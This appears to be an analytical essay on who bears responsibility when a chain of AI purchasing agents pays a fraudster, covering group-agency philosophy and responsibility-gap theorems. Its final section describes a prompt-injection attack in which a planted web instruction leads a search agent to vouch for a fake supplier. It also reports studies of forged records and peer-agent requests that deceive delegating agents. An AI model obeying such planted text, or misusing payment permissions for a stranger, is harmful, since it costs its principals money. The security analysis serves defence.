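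With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's example, three judges each reject a different one of the three conditions for breach of contract, so they all think the defendant is not liable. Yet each condition has majority support, so the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable. List adds that, more generally, a democratic group that wants consistent judgements on several connected questions must sometimes depart from the majority view on one of them. The group's judgement on that question still depends on its members' views, but on all the connected questions rather than that one alone.

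Suppose X's panel used the premise-based procedure and A then lost the money. Members 2 and 3 could say they had thought A should not order alone. But if A's checks were unreliable, members 1 and 2 had misjudged them, perhaps carelessly, and whoever chose the procedure could have known it might produce this result. So the dilemma shows that X can hold a view that most of its decision-makers reject, but showing that X deserves blame requires a further argument.

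### What makes an agent responsible

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility:

1. Moral agency: the entity can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to that information.
3. Control: it can choose between its options.

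A dog fails the first condition, although it has goals and acts on them. Many companies can meet all three, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and procedures for carrying out their decisions. Pettit calls such companies "conversable". If the hospital objected that A should never order from an unverified supplier, X could consider the objection, accept it and change A's settings.

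This does not excuse the people at X. List holds them responsible to the extent that they knowingly carried out a decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. But he thinks their shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) takes the weaker view that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its human members. The difference matters if everyone at X took due care but X's procedures were still bad. List could then blame X, but on the weaker view it is hard to see who or what could be blamed.

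### Can a designed system be to blame?

List extends his argument from companies to AI systems. Both are non-human, and both can pursue goals in ways that no individual chose. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet his three conditions, though he thought in 2021 that existing systems did not.

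List's first condition requires an agent to make judgements about right and wrong and to respond to them. Language models can now discuss whether an action is wrong and give reasons, so A might seem conversable. But if C can explain why payments need checking and then skips its own check, it has met at most the first part of the condition.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that the parallel between companies and machines fails because machines lack the control that responsibility requires. If someone secretly implanted in a person the beliefs and desires that led to a theft, the thief would be doing what they wanted but would not be to blame. Courtenage thinks designers relate to their machines in a similar way. People design companies too, but a company makes its choices through members who can choose freely, so it can still be responsible.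 Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, likewise argue that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

Parents and schools also shape what people believe and want, so this argument needs a standard for how much shaping is too much. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible. It is unclear whether a language model would qualify, because its developers train it to behave in certain ways but do not write its beliefs one by one.

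Courtenage is less persuaded by two other objections, that machines are not conscious and that they cannot suffer punishment. The second was Sparrow's reason for not holding the weapon responsible. Companies are not conscious and do not suffer either, yet people blame and punish them.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be morally accountable without being blameworthy. As Courtenage reports, they held that such agents can be the source of actions open to moral judgement but cannot be blamed, because they "lack a psychological component". Floridi and Sanders compared them to search-and-rescue dogs, which do good without being morally responsible for it. People could modify, disconnect or delete a harmful agent instead of punishing it.

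"Accountable" has a weaker meaning here than in Bovens's definition, because the agent does not have to explain itself to anyone. In the hospital case, C would be accountable for paying without a check, and Z should repair C or switch it off. This might protect the next customer, but it would not get the hospital its money or an explanation.

Calling C accountable could also make people more lenient towards Z. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that people blamed humans and autonomous machines in much the same way for breaking a norm. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was a human or a machine. List insists that the people behind an AI system would keep their share of responsibility, but this finding suggests the public might not agree.

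### List's proposal and Da Silva's reply

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Assets, guarantees or insurance might have to back the arrangement so that victims could collect compensation. If nobody can realistically build a responsible system, List would consider strict liability for the owners or operators of autonomous systems, as in the food industry. He wants to prevent companies from delegating risky decisions to a machine and then escaping the consequences by blaming the algorithm.

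To meet the first condition, engineers could program moral rules into the system or train it on examples of good decisions. List expects that it would be easier to verify in advance that a system will follow fixed rules, but that examples may capture human moral judgement better.

Da Silva's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* rejects both conditions. He argues that the first is too demanding, because it may be technically infeasible to build moral agents, and banning all other AI systems would deprive people of major benefits. Doctors often misdiagnose and sometimes injure their patients. If a diagnostic system makes fewer errors, Da Silva sees little reason to keep it from patients until it can reason morally, since regulators can test it and take it off the market. Some of his doubts about what AI can do now seem outdated, but this point does not depend on them, because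 a system can be useful and safe without being a moral agent.

Da Silva objects to the second condition on grounds of fairness. A liability transfer is needed only when no person is fully responsible for the harm, so whoever accepts the liability will bear more than their share. Companies at least have natural candidates to accept it, because their members make up the company and some have agreed to answer for it, but neither is true of an AI system. The most plausible arrangement he can find is that those who agreed to answer for a company also answer for its AI systems. But that is an ordinary norm of group responsibility, so List's theory of artificial agents adds nothing to it. Da Silva also points out that no-fault insurance could compensate patients without holding anyone liable for harm they were not responsible for.

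Da Silva seems right about a single agent. If X should answer for A, this is because X is a company that put A to use, whether or not A is an agent in any deep sense. A chain of agents is harder because the ordinary norm makes each company answer only for its own agent. An arrangement made in advance could transfer responsibility for the whole purchase to one company. This would be less unfair if that company agreed to it and charged for the risk. Da Silva considers a similar defence and replies that somebody still has to say who could justifiably accept the role. X is a plausible choice because A starts each purchase and picks the other agents, but so is Z, the last company able to stop the payment.

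### Groups with both human and AI members

X is partly made of software, since A does work an employee might once have done. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether such a group can still be culpable. He assumes that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog lacks this grasp, and many philosophers think current AI systems do too. A company gets its grasp from its members, and if AI agents replace some of them, the remaining people can still supply it.

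But Storrs-Fox argues that the group is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring this moral grasp to bear on that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. He does not specify what part would be appropriate. Suppose a buyer at X reviews every new supplier. The buyer could have asked whether it was acceptable to risk the hospital's money on an unverified record, so X could be culpable for the order. If A orders within seconds and nobody at X sees the order until the next day, X may not be culpable for it. X could still be culpable for letting A work this way, because people made that decision.

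Storrs-Fox argues that the mixed group, A, may be the only group agent, because its human members may not form one by themselves. If so, we could not simply ignore A and blame the humans as a group. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, do not have goals as a group or act as a unit, and this would not change if AI agents replaced all of their right-handed colleagues.

Blaming such a group can have practical effects. A representative can apologise on its behalf, as the British prime minister did in 2024 for the state's part in giving thousands of patients contaminated blood. The group can also pay compensation or fines, and regulators can restrict its activities. Courtenage suggests that a boycott turns customers' anger into something a company can react to. All of these work because somebody in the group notices the loss of money or reputation and can change how the group behaves.

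### Do temporary agents resemble companies?

The comparison between companies and agents is weakest here, because a court can order a company to pay from what it owns, whereas an agent like C usually owns nothing and moves its customers' money. List's proposal allows for this by requiring assets or insurance, but as Da Silva points out, whether an AI system should hold such funds depends on whether it should be a legal person. If Z holds them instead, Z answers for the harm rather than C.

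A company also usually lasts long enough for someone to complain to it, investigate it and check whether it has improved, but Z might start a copy of C to handle one payment and delete it a minute later. If a regulator banned that copy, Z could start another with the same model and instructions. Banning every copy would be more effective, but the penalty would fall on Z, which would have to rebuild its service.

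Finally, a fine gives a company's owners and managers a reason to prevent the next harm, whereas C has no human members whose income or careers depend on its record. Its developers would have to choose to train it to avoid penalties, and it would be simpler to fine the developers directly. This does not rule out an artificial agent with its own funds, a permanent identity and a record that affects its future, and some companies are shells that have no money and dissolve when sued. But companies usually have the features that make sanctions work, and agents like A, B and C lack them unless somebody provides them.

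### Is a chain of agents one agent?

Even if A, B and C could not be responsible separately, they might form a group that could be. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers the least demanding test, which counts a group as one agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. To apply the test, a researcher models how every member responds to a change in incentives, then builds a simpler model in which the whole group has a single goal. The simpler model is valid if the same changes lead to the same outcomes in both.

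To illustrate this, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The simpler model treated each country as one agent trying to maximise $aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$, where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the total for all countries, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are constants. The first two terms give the country's benefit from polluting, which eventually declines, and the third gives the harm from everyone's pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences and compared the model's predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes.

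The model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's when each country used the median vote, and 95% lower when each country used payments to make citizens report their preferences truthfully. The error was 9% higher than the baseline's when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The citizens were the same in each case, so how well a country could be modelled as one agent depended on how it made decisions.

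A chain of purchasing agents might pass this test. If one supplier raises the price of gloves and A, B and C reliably switch to another, treating them as a single buyer who wants cheap gloves may help predict their behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning, in which one component chooses actions that are rated highly by another, which only predicts rewards. Together the two components aim at the reward, though neither does so alone. However, the hospital's chain formed for a single purchase, which gives little opportunity to test such a prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues also do not claim that agency consists only of goal-directed behaviour, and they do not offer their test as a test of responsibility.

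By List's account, the chain is not a group agent, because an investigator can explain the purchase completely by saying what A, B and C each did. It is even further from being a responsible agent. No procedure combined what the three agents knew or weighed whether the payment was right. C could have stopped the payment, but the chain had no way to decide to stop it, and nobody could have raised an objection with the chain as a whole.

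Knudsen (2024), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, opposes restricting responsibility to groups with all the capacities of a responsible individual. People also resent what he calls aberrant groups, which lack one or more of these capacities, and he thinks philosophers overlook how varied responsible groups are. On this view, a loosely organised movement or a badly run company might be responsible. It is much less plausible that the chain was, since it lacked all the capacities List names and had ceased to exist by the time the hospital noticed its loss.

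*The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay about a collective of AI agents, warns that human observers of a complex collective act tend to look for a leader to blame, even if the most visible agent was not the main source of what happened. In the hospital case, they would blame A because it was the orchestrator, although B supplied the false record and C released the money.

Storrs-Fox would often require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, so that a group could answer for what they do. A, B and C arguably meet this requirement already, as members of X, Y and Z. But none of these groups carried out the whole purchase. To change that, the three companies could set up a joint body with its own funds, a procedure for approving large payments, and staff who could refuse them. That body could be a group agent by List's account, and the hospital could complain to it about the whole purchase.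 The body would have to exist before A looked for a supplier.

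## Can a decision process be designed so that someone is always responsible?

Companies X, Y and Z could also stay separate and change who decides what, and in which order, so that somebody is responsible whatever happens. Researchers in logic and game theory have studied when this is possible. They describe a decision process as a tree in which an agent makes a choice at each fork and each path ends in an outcome. An agent can be a person, an institution or an AI system.

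### Who could have prevented the outcome?

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines an agent as counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process leading to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and rejected this principle in 1969.

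Suppose three officers must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a missile. If all three do, each is responsible for the launch, because each could have prevented it by refusing. If anyone refuses, nobody is responsible for the missile staying on the ground, because no officer could have guaranteed a launch. This matters if the missile was meant to stop an attack, because people would want to know who failed to fire it. In this literature, a responsibility gap (or void) is an outcome for which no agent is responsible.

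Responsibility gaps can remain when agents act in turn. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of clemency in US states where a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and the governor both agree. The board votes first. If it refuses, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board.

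The hospital's purchase works the same way. C is responsible for the lost €50,000, because it acted last and could have refused to pay. But if A rejects every supplier and the hospital runs out of gloves, nobody in the chain is responsible for the shortage. C never received an order, and A could not have guaranteed a purchase because C might have refused to pay.

The definition also covers agents few people would blame. C could have prevented the fraud by refusing every payment, so it counts as responsible even if no check would have exposed the false record. Counterfactual responsibility is therefore more plausible as a necessary condition for blame than as a sufficient one.

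### An agent who can settle the outcome either way

Jiang and Naumov, who studied diffusion, also found that if all agents know what the others have done so far, a process has no responsibility gaps exactly when every path through it contains a point at which one agent could have settled the outcome either way. Such a process is an "elected dictatorship", because the earlier choices in effect elect the agent who decides.

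This condition is enough because an officer who can either launch the missile or keep it on the ground could have prevented whichever of the two happens. The condition is also necessary, though this is less obvious. The theorem implies that if any path lacks a single agent with both powers, some path will end with nobody responsible, even if one agent can prevent a launch early on and another can force one later.

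Two officers could give advice and the third could decide alone, which would remove the gap in the missile case. For the purchase, the simplest such design lets the orchestrator, A, make the final decision. C would have to make any payment A ordered, and A would be responsible both for paying a fraudster and for leaving the shelves empty.

But C can refuse so that it can catch A's mistakes. The long-standing rule that whoever initiates a payment should not also approve it creates a gap in the theorem's sense, because either party can block the payment and so neither can guarantee it. A hospital might reasonably accept that nobody is responsible for some late deliveries if the alternative is letting one deceived agent send the money by itself.

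This design also leaves a moral gap. The theorem applies to machines as well as people, so A can be the deciding agent. If A is not a fitting target of blame, some agent will always be formally responsible, but there will be nobody to blame. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That moral or legal rule does not follow from any theorem about decision trees. X could instead have a human buyer release or refuse each payment.

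The buyer would also need enough information. Suppose an order to a real supplier and an order to a fraudster look the same on the buyer's screen. Each order has a correct choice, but no rule the buyer could follow would get both right. When agents lack such information, the theorem's condition splits into a stricter version, the "epistemic" elected dictatorship, and a looser "semi-epistemic" one. Jiang and Naumov report that the processes without gaps lie strictly between the two. Giving someone the final say may therefore not close the gap if that person cannot see the evidence.

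### Responsibility for not doing one's best

In most groups no member can guarantee an outcome, but people still blame members who made a bad one more likely. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) therefore uses a weaker test than requiring a guarantee. Under this test, a person is responsible for an outcome if they could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

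By this test, an officer who refuses to turn a key is responsible for the missile staying on the ground, since turning it would have contributed nothing to that result. A would likewise be responsible for the empty shelves. But some gaps remain. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, so each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central. They guess differently, and neither is responsible for the missed meeting because neither had an option that made it less likely.

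Braham and van Hees also examine a problem they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. Whoever voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of whoever voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

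They prove that a process with no voids and no fragmentation must have a dictator, an agent who can force any possible outcome from the start. This is a stricter condition than an elected dictatorship, in which the deciding agent may emerge during the process. They would rather accept fragmentation than dictators or voids. In the hospital case, fragmentation would mean that Y answers for the false record and Z for the unchecked payment. That seems fair, but somebody would have to judge which failure was worse, and both companies could dispute the answer.

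Voids can also arise when everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what happens. The earlier case where X and Z did not know their agents shared a language model comes close to this. Braham and van Hees think such voids are rare in committees but concede that their reasons are much less convincing elsewhere.

Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, ask which voting rules can produce a responsibility void. They study groups whose members vote on several yes-or-no questions, and the group's answers determine the decision, as in the discursive dilemma. They hold a member responsible for a decision if some other vote would avoid it in every case where the member's actual vote would, and in at least one further case.

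The discursive dilemma has no void by this test if members may vote untruthfully. Any of the three members who wanted to stop X from letting A order alone could have voted no on both premises, but none did.

But other rules produce voids. In one example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. The government will adopt the policy only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus only when society needs one, and always when it does. All three experts answer that the policy creates no serious inequality, that it produces a surplus and that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects it.

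Suppose the rejection was a mistake. No expert is responsible for it, because without knowing how the others would vote, none had a safer vote than the one they cast. The majority settles each question, so an expert's answer about the surplus matters only if the other two disagree about it. In that case, answering "no surplus" would lead the government to adopt the policy if the majority saw no need for a surplus, but to reject it if the majority saw a need. The same problem arises with the question about need.

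Responsibility voids can arise when the same answer to a question may count for or against a decision, depending on the other answers. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a rule cannot produce voids if each answer always counts in the same direction. Suppose three checking agents vote on whether a supplier's bank account has changed and whether its address has changed. C pays only if majorities find both changes or neither, on the theory that a supplier who moves may also switch banks. By the theorem, no checker would ever be responsible for a payment. This void would disappear if C refused to pay whenever a majority found either change.

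Still, the way to avoid all responsibility for a payment under the safer rule is to report a change whether or not there was one. That may be acceptable for a politician in a committee, but a checking agent's job is to report what it finds. If false reports are ruled out, a responsibility void can return, because honest checkers may have had no better option.

### Too many responsible parties

If three officers are guilty, each can blame the other two. Naumov and Tao use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where at least two agents are counterfactually responsible for the same outcome, and they warn of a "circle of blame".

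Suppose that, under the US Constitution, Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill, and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, there was no President to veto bills, so only Congress was responsible for a bill's failure.

Their main theorem concerns processes in which agents act in turn and know every earlier choice. Such a process without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and if it also has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. One example is lawmaking under the Constitution, where Congress can get either result by killing a bill or by passing it and overriding a veto.

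If A and C were the only agents in the purchase, they could avoid diffusion only by giving one of them control of the result from the start. Three agents can avoid it even if none of them has that control at the start. In Naumov and Tao's hypothetical example, a colonial assembly can send a bill to the governor or the king, and the final decision then goes to either the assembly or the king, so exactly one party is in charge by the last step.

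The order of decisions also matters. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to appear in the same colour. If they choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, both men can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible. But having people decide in sequence cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, and it does not always remove gaps, as the clemency case shows.

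Checking a large process for either problem is also hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method is likely to exist, even when every agent acts only once and in a fixed order. An engineer could list every combination of choices for A, B and C, but 20 agents that each make one yes-or-no choice have more than a million combinations.

### Responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible

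If a gap remains, somebody may be responsible for the gap itself. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility and give the example of a paper submitted to a conference. If a reviewer ignores the paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the conference chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

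The main example has three factories on a river, each holding 20 kg of a pollutant. It takes 15 kg to kill the fish, and the factories decide in turn whether to dump their pollutant. If only the third dumps, it is responsible, since it could have saved the fish. If the first holds back and the second dumps, the second could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because the third might have dumped too. But by holding back, the second could have ensured that the third would be responsible for any deaths, so it has second-order responsibility. If the first factory dumps, it has third-order responsibility, because by holding back it could have ensured that, if the fish died, either the third would be responsible or the second would have second-order responsibility.

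Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than $n$. In the clemency case, the board has second-order responsibility because its support would have left the decision to the governor. A has second-order responsibility for the empty shelves. If X's decision to let A choose its own partners counts as the first move, X may be responsible for later responsibility gaps.

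This gives the hospital a better starting point than a circle of three companies, and it fits the earlier suggestion that somebody at X may be to blame for how A was allowed to work. However, the accusation gets weaker at each higher order. Blaming a factory for killing fish is a stronger accusation than blaming it for failing to ensure that a second factory could be blamed for failing to ensure that a third could be. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of agents, but A found B during the purchase.

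### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that for some systems, no way of assigning responsibility can work. It considers feedback loops with at least one human and at least one AI agent. In its medical example, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a physician reviews the recommended treatment, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic agent.

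An accountability framework, in their sense, gives each agent a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. It must satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: an agent's share cannot exceed the probability that the outcome had, given the agent's action and what it knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
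4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in a loop of $n$ members. The proof then has four steps:

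1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by Attributability nobody else has a share.
2. To foresee such an outcome, a member would have to predict what the autonomous agents will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can foresee it with a probability above $1-\Lambda$.
3. By Foreseeability, no share exceeds $1-\Lambda$, so all the shares together come to at most $n(1-\Lambda)$.
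4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if $n(1-\Lambda)<1$, which is the same as $\Lambda>1-1/n$.

For a loop of three members, the threshold is $1-1/3$, or about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. The three together can bear at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 that belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples fall below the threshold. They assign the medical system an autonomy of 0.175 and a group of trading agents 0.621, both with loops of three. They also generated 3,000 random systems and found a sharp boundary exactly where the formula predicts. They acknowledge that this tests only whether their model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

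The theorem does not cover the hospital's purchase, because no human was part of a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that systems without such loops are always governable, however autonomous their agents are. The purchase should raise some doubt about that claim, since it is hard to say who is responsible for it even without such a loop.

### Does the proof work?

The proof goes wrong at the second step. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that what a member knows has little mutual information with the outcome, meaning that it does little to reduce uncertainty about which outcome will occur. They conclude that the member must give the outcome a low probability, but this does not follow. Suppose C pays 95% of the orders it receives. A buyer who knows nothing specific to today's order can still give payment a probability of 0.95, even though the buyer's knowledge has no mutual information with the outcome.

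One bound in the appendix is the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on what the agent knows, but the bound used in the theorem omits that probability.

The second step does not hold in general. Suppose a loop of three has an autonomy of 0.8, nobody outside it can affect the result, and C either pays or does not. According to the proof, each member gives a probability of at most 0.2 to payment and at most 0.2 to non-payment, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

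Suppose instead that each member gives each outcome a probability of about 0.5 and has some influence on it. Then each can bear a third of the responsibility for whatever happens. If the required minimum share is no more than a third, this allocation satisfies all four axioms at a level of autonomy where the theorem rules out any such framework, so the theorem is false as stated.

### Should foresight limit a person's share?

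The axioms conflict even in a case with no AI, so a better proof would not help much. Suppose a man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. The probability of death was one in six, so the man can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility under Foreseeability. Nobody else contributed, so nobody else can bear any under Attributability. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, but at least five sixths of the responsibility is left unassigned.

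Surely he is fully responsible for the death. In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) consider a similar case, in which someone shoots at an innocent prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. They assign the shooter full responsibility, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by pointing to their own uncertainty.

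Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that acceptable frameworks always exist below their threshold. Their argument assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for the man with the revolver. They base this assumption on a legal test of causation, but that test determines which conditions produced a harm, not how likely anyone thought the harm was.

They defend the cap on shares partly by citing the idea in tort law that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That idea is meant for cases in which a court cannot tell afterwards who caused the harm. The man with the revolver undoubtedly caused the death, even though it was uncertain beforehand whether he would.

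The cap would have strange results for companies. If X knew that A had a 1% chance of sending a payment to a fraudster, X could never bear more than 1% of the responsibility for a loss, however easily it could have reduced the risk. Most of the responsibility for any unlikely accident would disappear, whether or not autonomous agents were involved.

The cap also explains why the threshold rises with the size of the loop. Each new member can bear up to $1-\Lambda$, so a larger group can reach a total of 1 more easily. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. At an autonomy of 0.8, three members can bear only 0.6 in total, but six could bear 1.2. If this were right, X could solve the problem by adding three people to the loop who each had a little influence and understood as little as everyone else. The problem of many hands suggests that adding people makes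 it harder to hold anyone responsible. In one passage, Tibebu and Shemtaga wrongly write that smaller loops put fewer systems above the threshold.

Without the cap, the contradiction goes away. The man with the revolver can bear all of the responsibility. In a loop, a framework can divide responsibility among the members in any way that gives a share only to those who made a difference. The axioms would then allow some divisions, but they would not determine which one is fair.

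Tibebu and Shemtaga still support a weaker claim, that the individual effects of agents in a loop need not add up to their joint effect. This happens outside loops too. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. If each was certain to fire, neither changed the probability of death, so neither is responsible at all under Tibebu and Shemtaga's definition of Attributability.

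Heitzig and Hiller use the example of two shooters to argue that responsibility need not be a fixed total divided among people. Each shooter may well bear more than half the responsibility a lone shooter would, so either the total can exceed 100% or people should stop adding up the shares. Courts can take a similar view when they hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Heitzig and Hiller tried several measures of responsibility and found none clearly best.

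Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals. They also accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. The result therefore applies to one way of dividing responsibility and does not show that accountability itself is impossible.

Foresight still matters for judging how much risk someone should have accepted. A one in six chance of killing a stranger is far too high. Whether a one in 100 chance of paying a fraudster is too high depends on what X, Y and Z could have done to lower it, and what they would have had to give up to do it.

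## What security risks does delegation between agents create?

The steps X, Y and Z could have taken to lower the risk depend on how a false record on a web page led to a payment of €50,000. The fraudster had no access to the hospital's money and never contacted C, the agent that could pay, but only had to write something that B would read.

### From a web page to a payment

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an agent's input and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Developers train models to put their principal's instructions first, but planted text can still override them, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out.

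Suppose the fraudster's page contained, besides the false record, an instruction to treat the supplier as already verified. The attack would then go as follows:

1. B reads the page while searching and takes the instruction as part of its task.
2. B tells A that the supplier is verified. A receives this as the answer to its own question, from an agent it selected, and nothing in the message shows that a stranger wrote the claim.
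3. A places the order and tells C to pay.
4. C receives a payment order through the proper channel and sends the money.

The claim looks more trustworthy after each step, although nobody has checked it. Triedman and colleagues call this effect "laundering", according to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026).

B could only search, but C had permission to pay, which is why the money left. This makes C a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 for a compiler that was allowed to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had no way to separate the authority its owner gave it from the user's request. C likewise had its authority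 from Z and the hospital, and used it for the fraudster.

Agents may also comply more readily with each other than with outsiders. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models always complied with malicious requests from a peer agent, even if they resisted the same requests when injected directly.

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". B is an example, because it gave a stranger's page the trust it owed to its principal. Chu also argues that a safeguard in one layer of a system cannot detect an attack in another. For example, a filter on the hospital's messages to A would have found nothing wrong, because the hospital's request was genuine.

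A page may enter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. By Chu's count, only 6.3% of the research deals with slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, on their suppliers or on their governance. That share is approximate because Chu classified the papers alone. Chu also found no benchmark that tests for slow attacks of any kind.

### Does a strong orchestrator protect the system?

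Wang and Mannby tested whether A, if it runs on a strong model, will catch a bad record that B misses. They used Claude Code and Codex, two coding products in which an orchestrator can hand work to cheaper sub-agents, and a simple system of their own.

The researchers invented 180 facts, such as who designed a certain agreement, and put the genuine record of each in a file store. They then added forged records that supported a wrong answer. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the registration line that every genuine record had. The researchers counted a "harmful revision" when an agent answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forged answer with it.

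| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Equally strong sub-agent reads them | Weaker sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert note | 1/180 | 0/180 | 20/180 |
| Codex, a false expert note | 0/180 | 1/180 | 44/180 |
| Their own system, several false sources | 0/540 | 11/540 | 553/900 |

The most important control used equally strong sub-agents. If delegation alone caused the errors, they should have appeared in that control too. In a second control, weaker sub-agents searched a store with no forgeries, and neither product made any harmful revisions in 180 trials, so the errors did not come from facts being garbled as agents passed them on.

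A third control dealt with the wording of the task. An orchestrator writes its own brief for a sub-agent and may ask for a summary instead of a choice between two names. Wang and Mannby therefore gave some sub-agents the original question word for word. They could do this only in their own system, so the wording of the brief may explain part of the effect in the two commercial products.

They conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. This roughly holds for the false expert note, which fooled Claude Code's weaker model 22 times when it worked alone and the whole system 20 times. But when they combined several kinds of forgery, the weaker model alone failed 136 times and the system failed 75 times, so the strong orchestrator helped. The system was still far less safe than the orchestrator alone, which failed only once when it read the same files itself.

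Which agent is weakest can also depend on the kind of deception. In simulations with 18 models, GPT-5.6-sol accepted every forged document but never accepted a peer's unsupported claim. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B accepted 8% of the forged documents and 51% of the claims. Across the 18 models, those that were better at resisting one kind of deception tended to be worse at resisting the other. X therefore could not find the weak point in its chain just by checking which agent runs on the cheapest model.

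The low error rates in the table's first column also depend on which forgery is used. A plain correction notice fooled Codex's orchestrator in 172 of 180 trials without any delegation. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from that notice, it fooled the orchestrators of both products almost every time. Delegation changes the outcome only for forgeries that a strong model would catch and a weaker one would miss.

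Explicit instructions to the reader failed in every system where Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgeries that worked contained no instructions and looked like records. The record in the original hospital example was also a false statement about a supplier, so a filter that searches incoming text for commands would let it through.

### What gets lost in a handover

Claude Code shows what the sub-agent told the orchestrator, so Wang and Mannby could check whether the warning was there. When the orchestrator opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out that their origin was missing in all 180 trials. The weaker sub-agent mentioned the problem in its report in only 96 of 180. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 trials without a warning and in 21 of the 96 with one.

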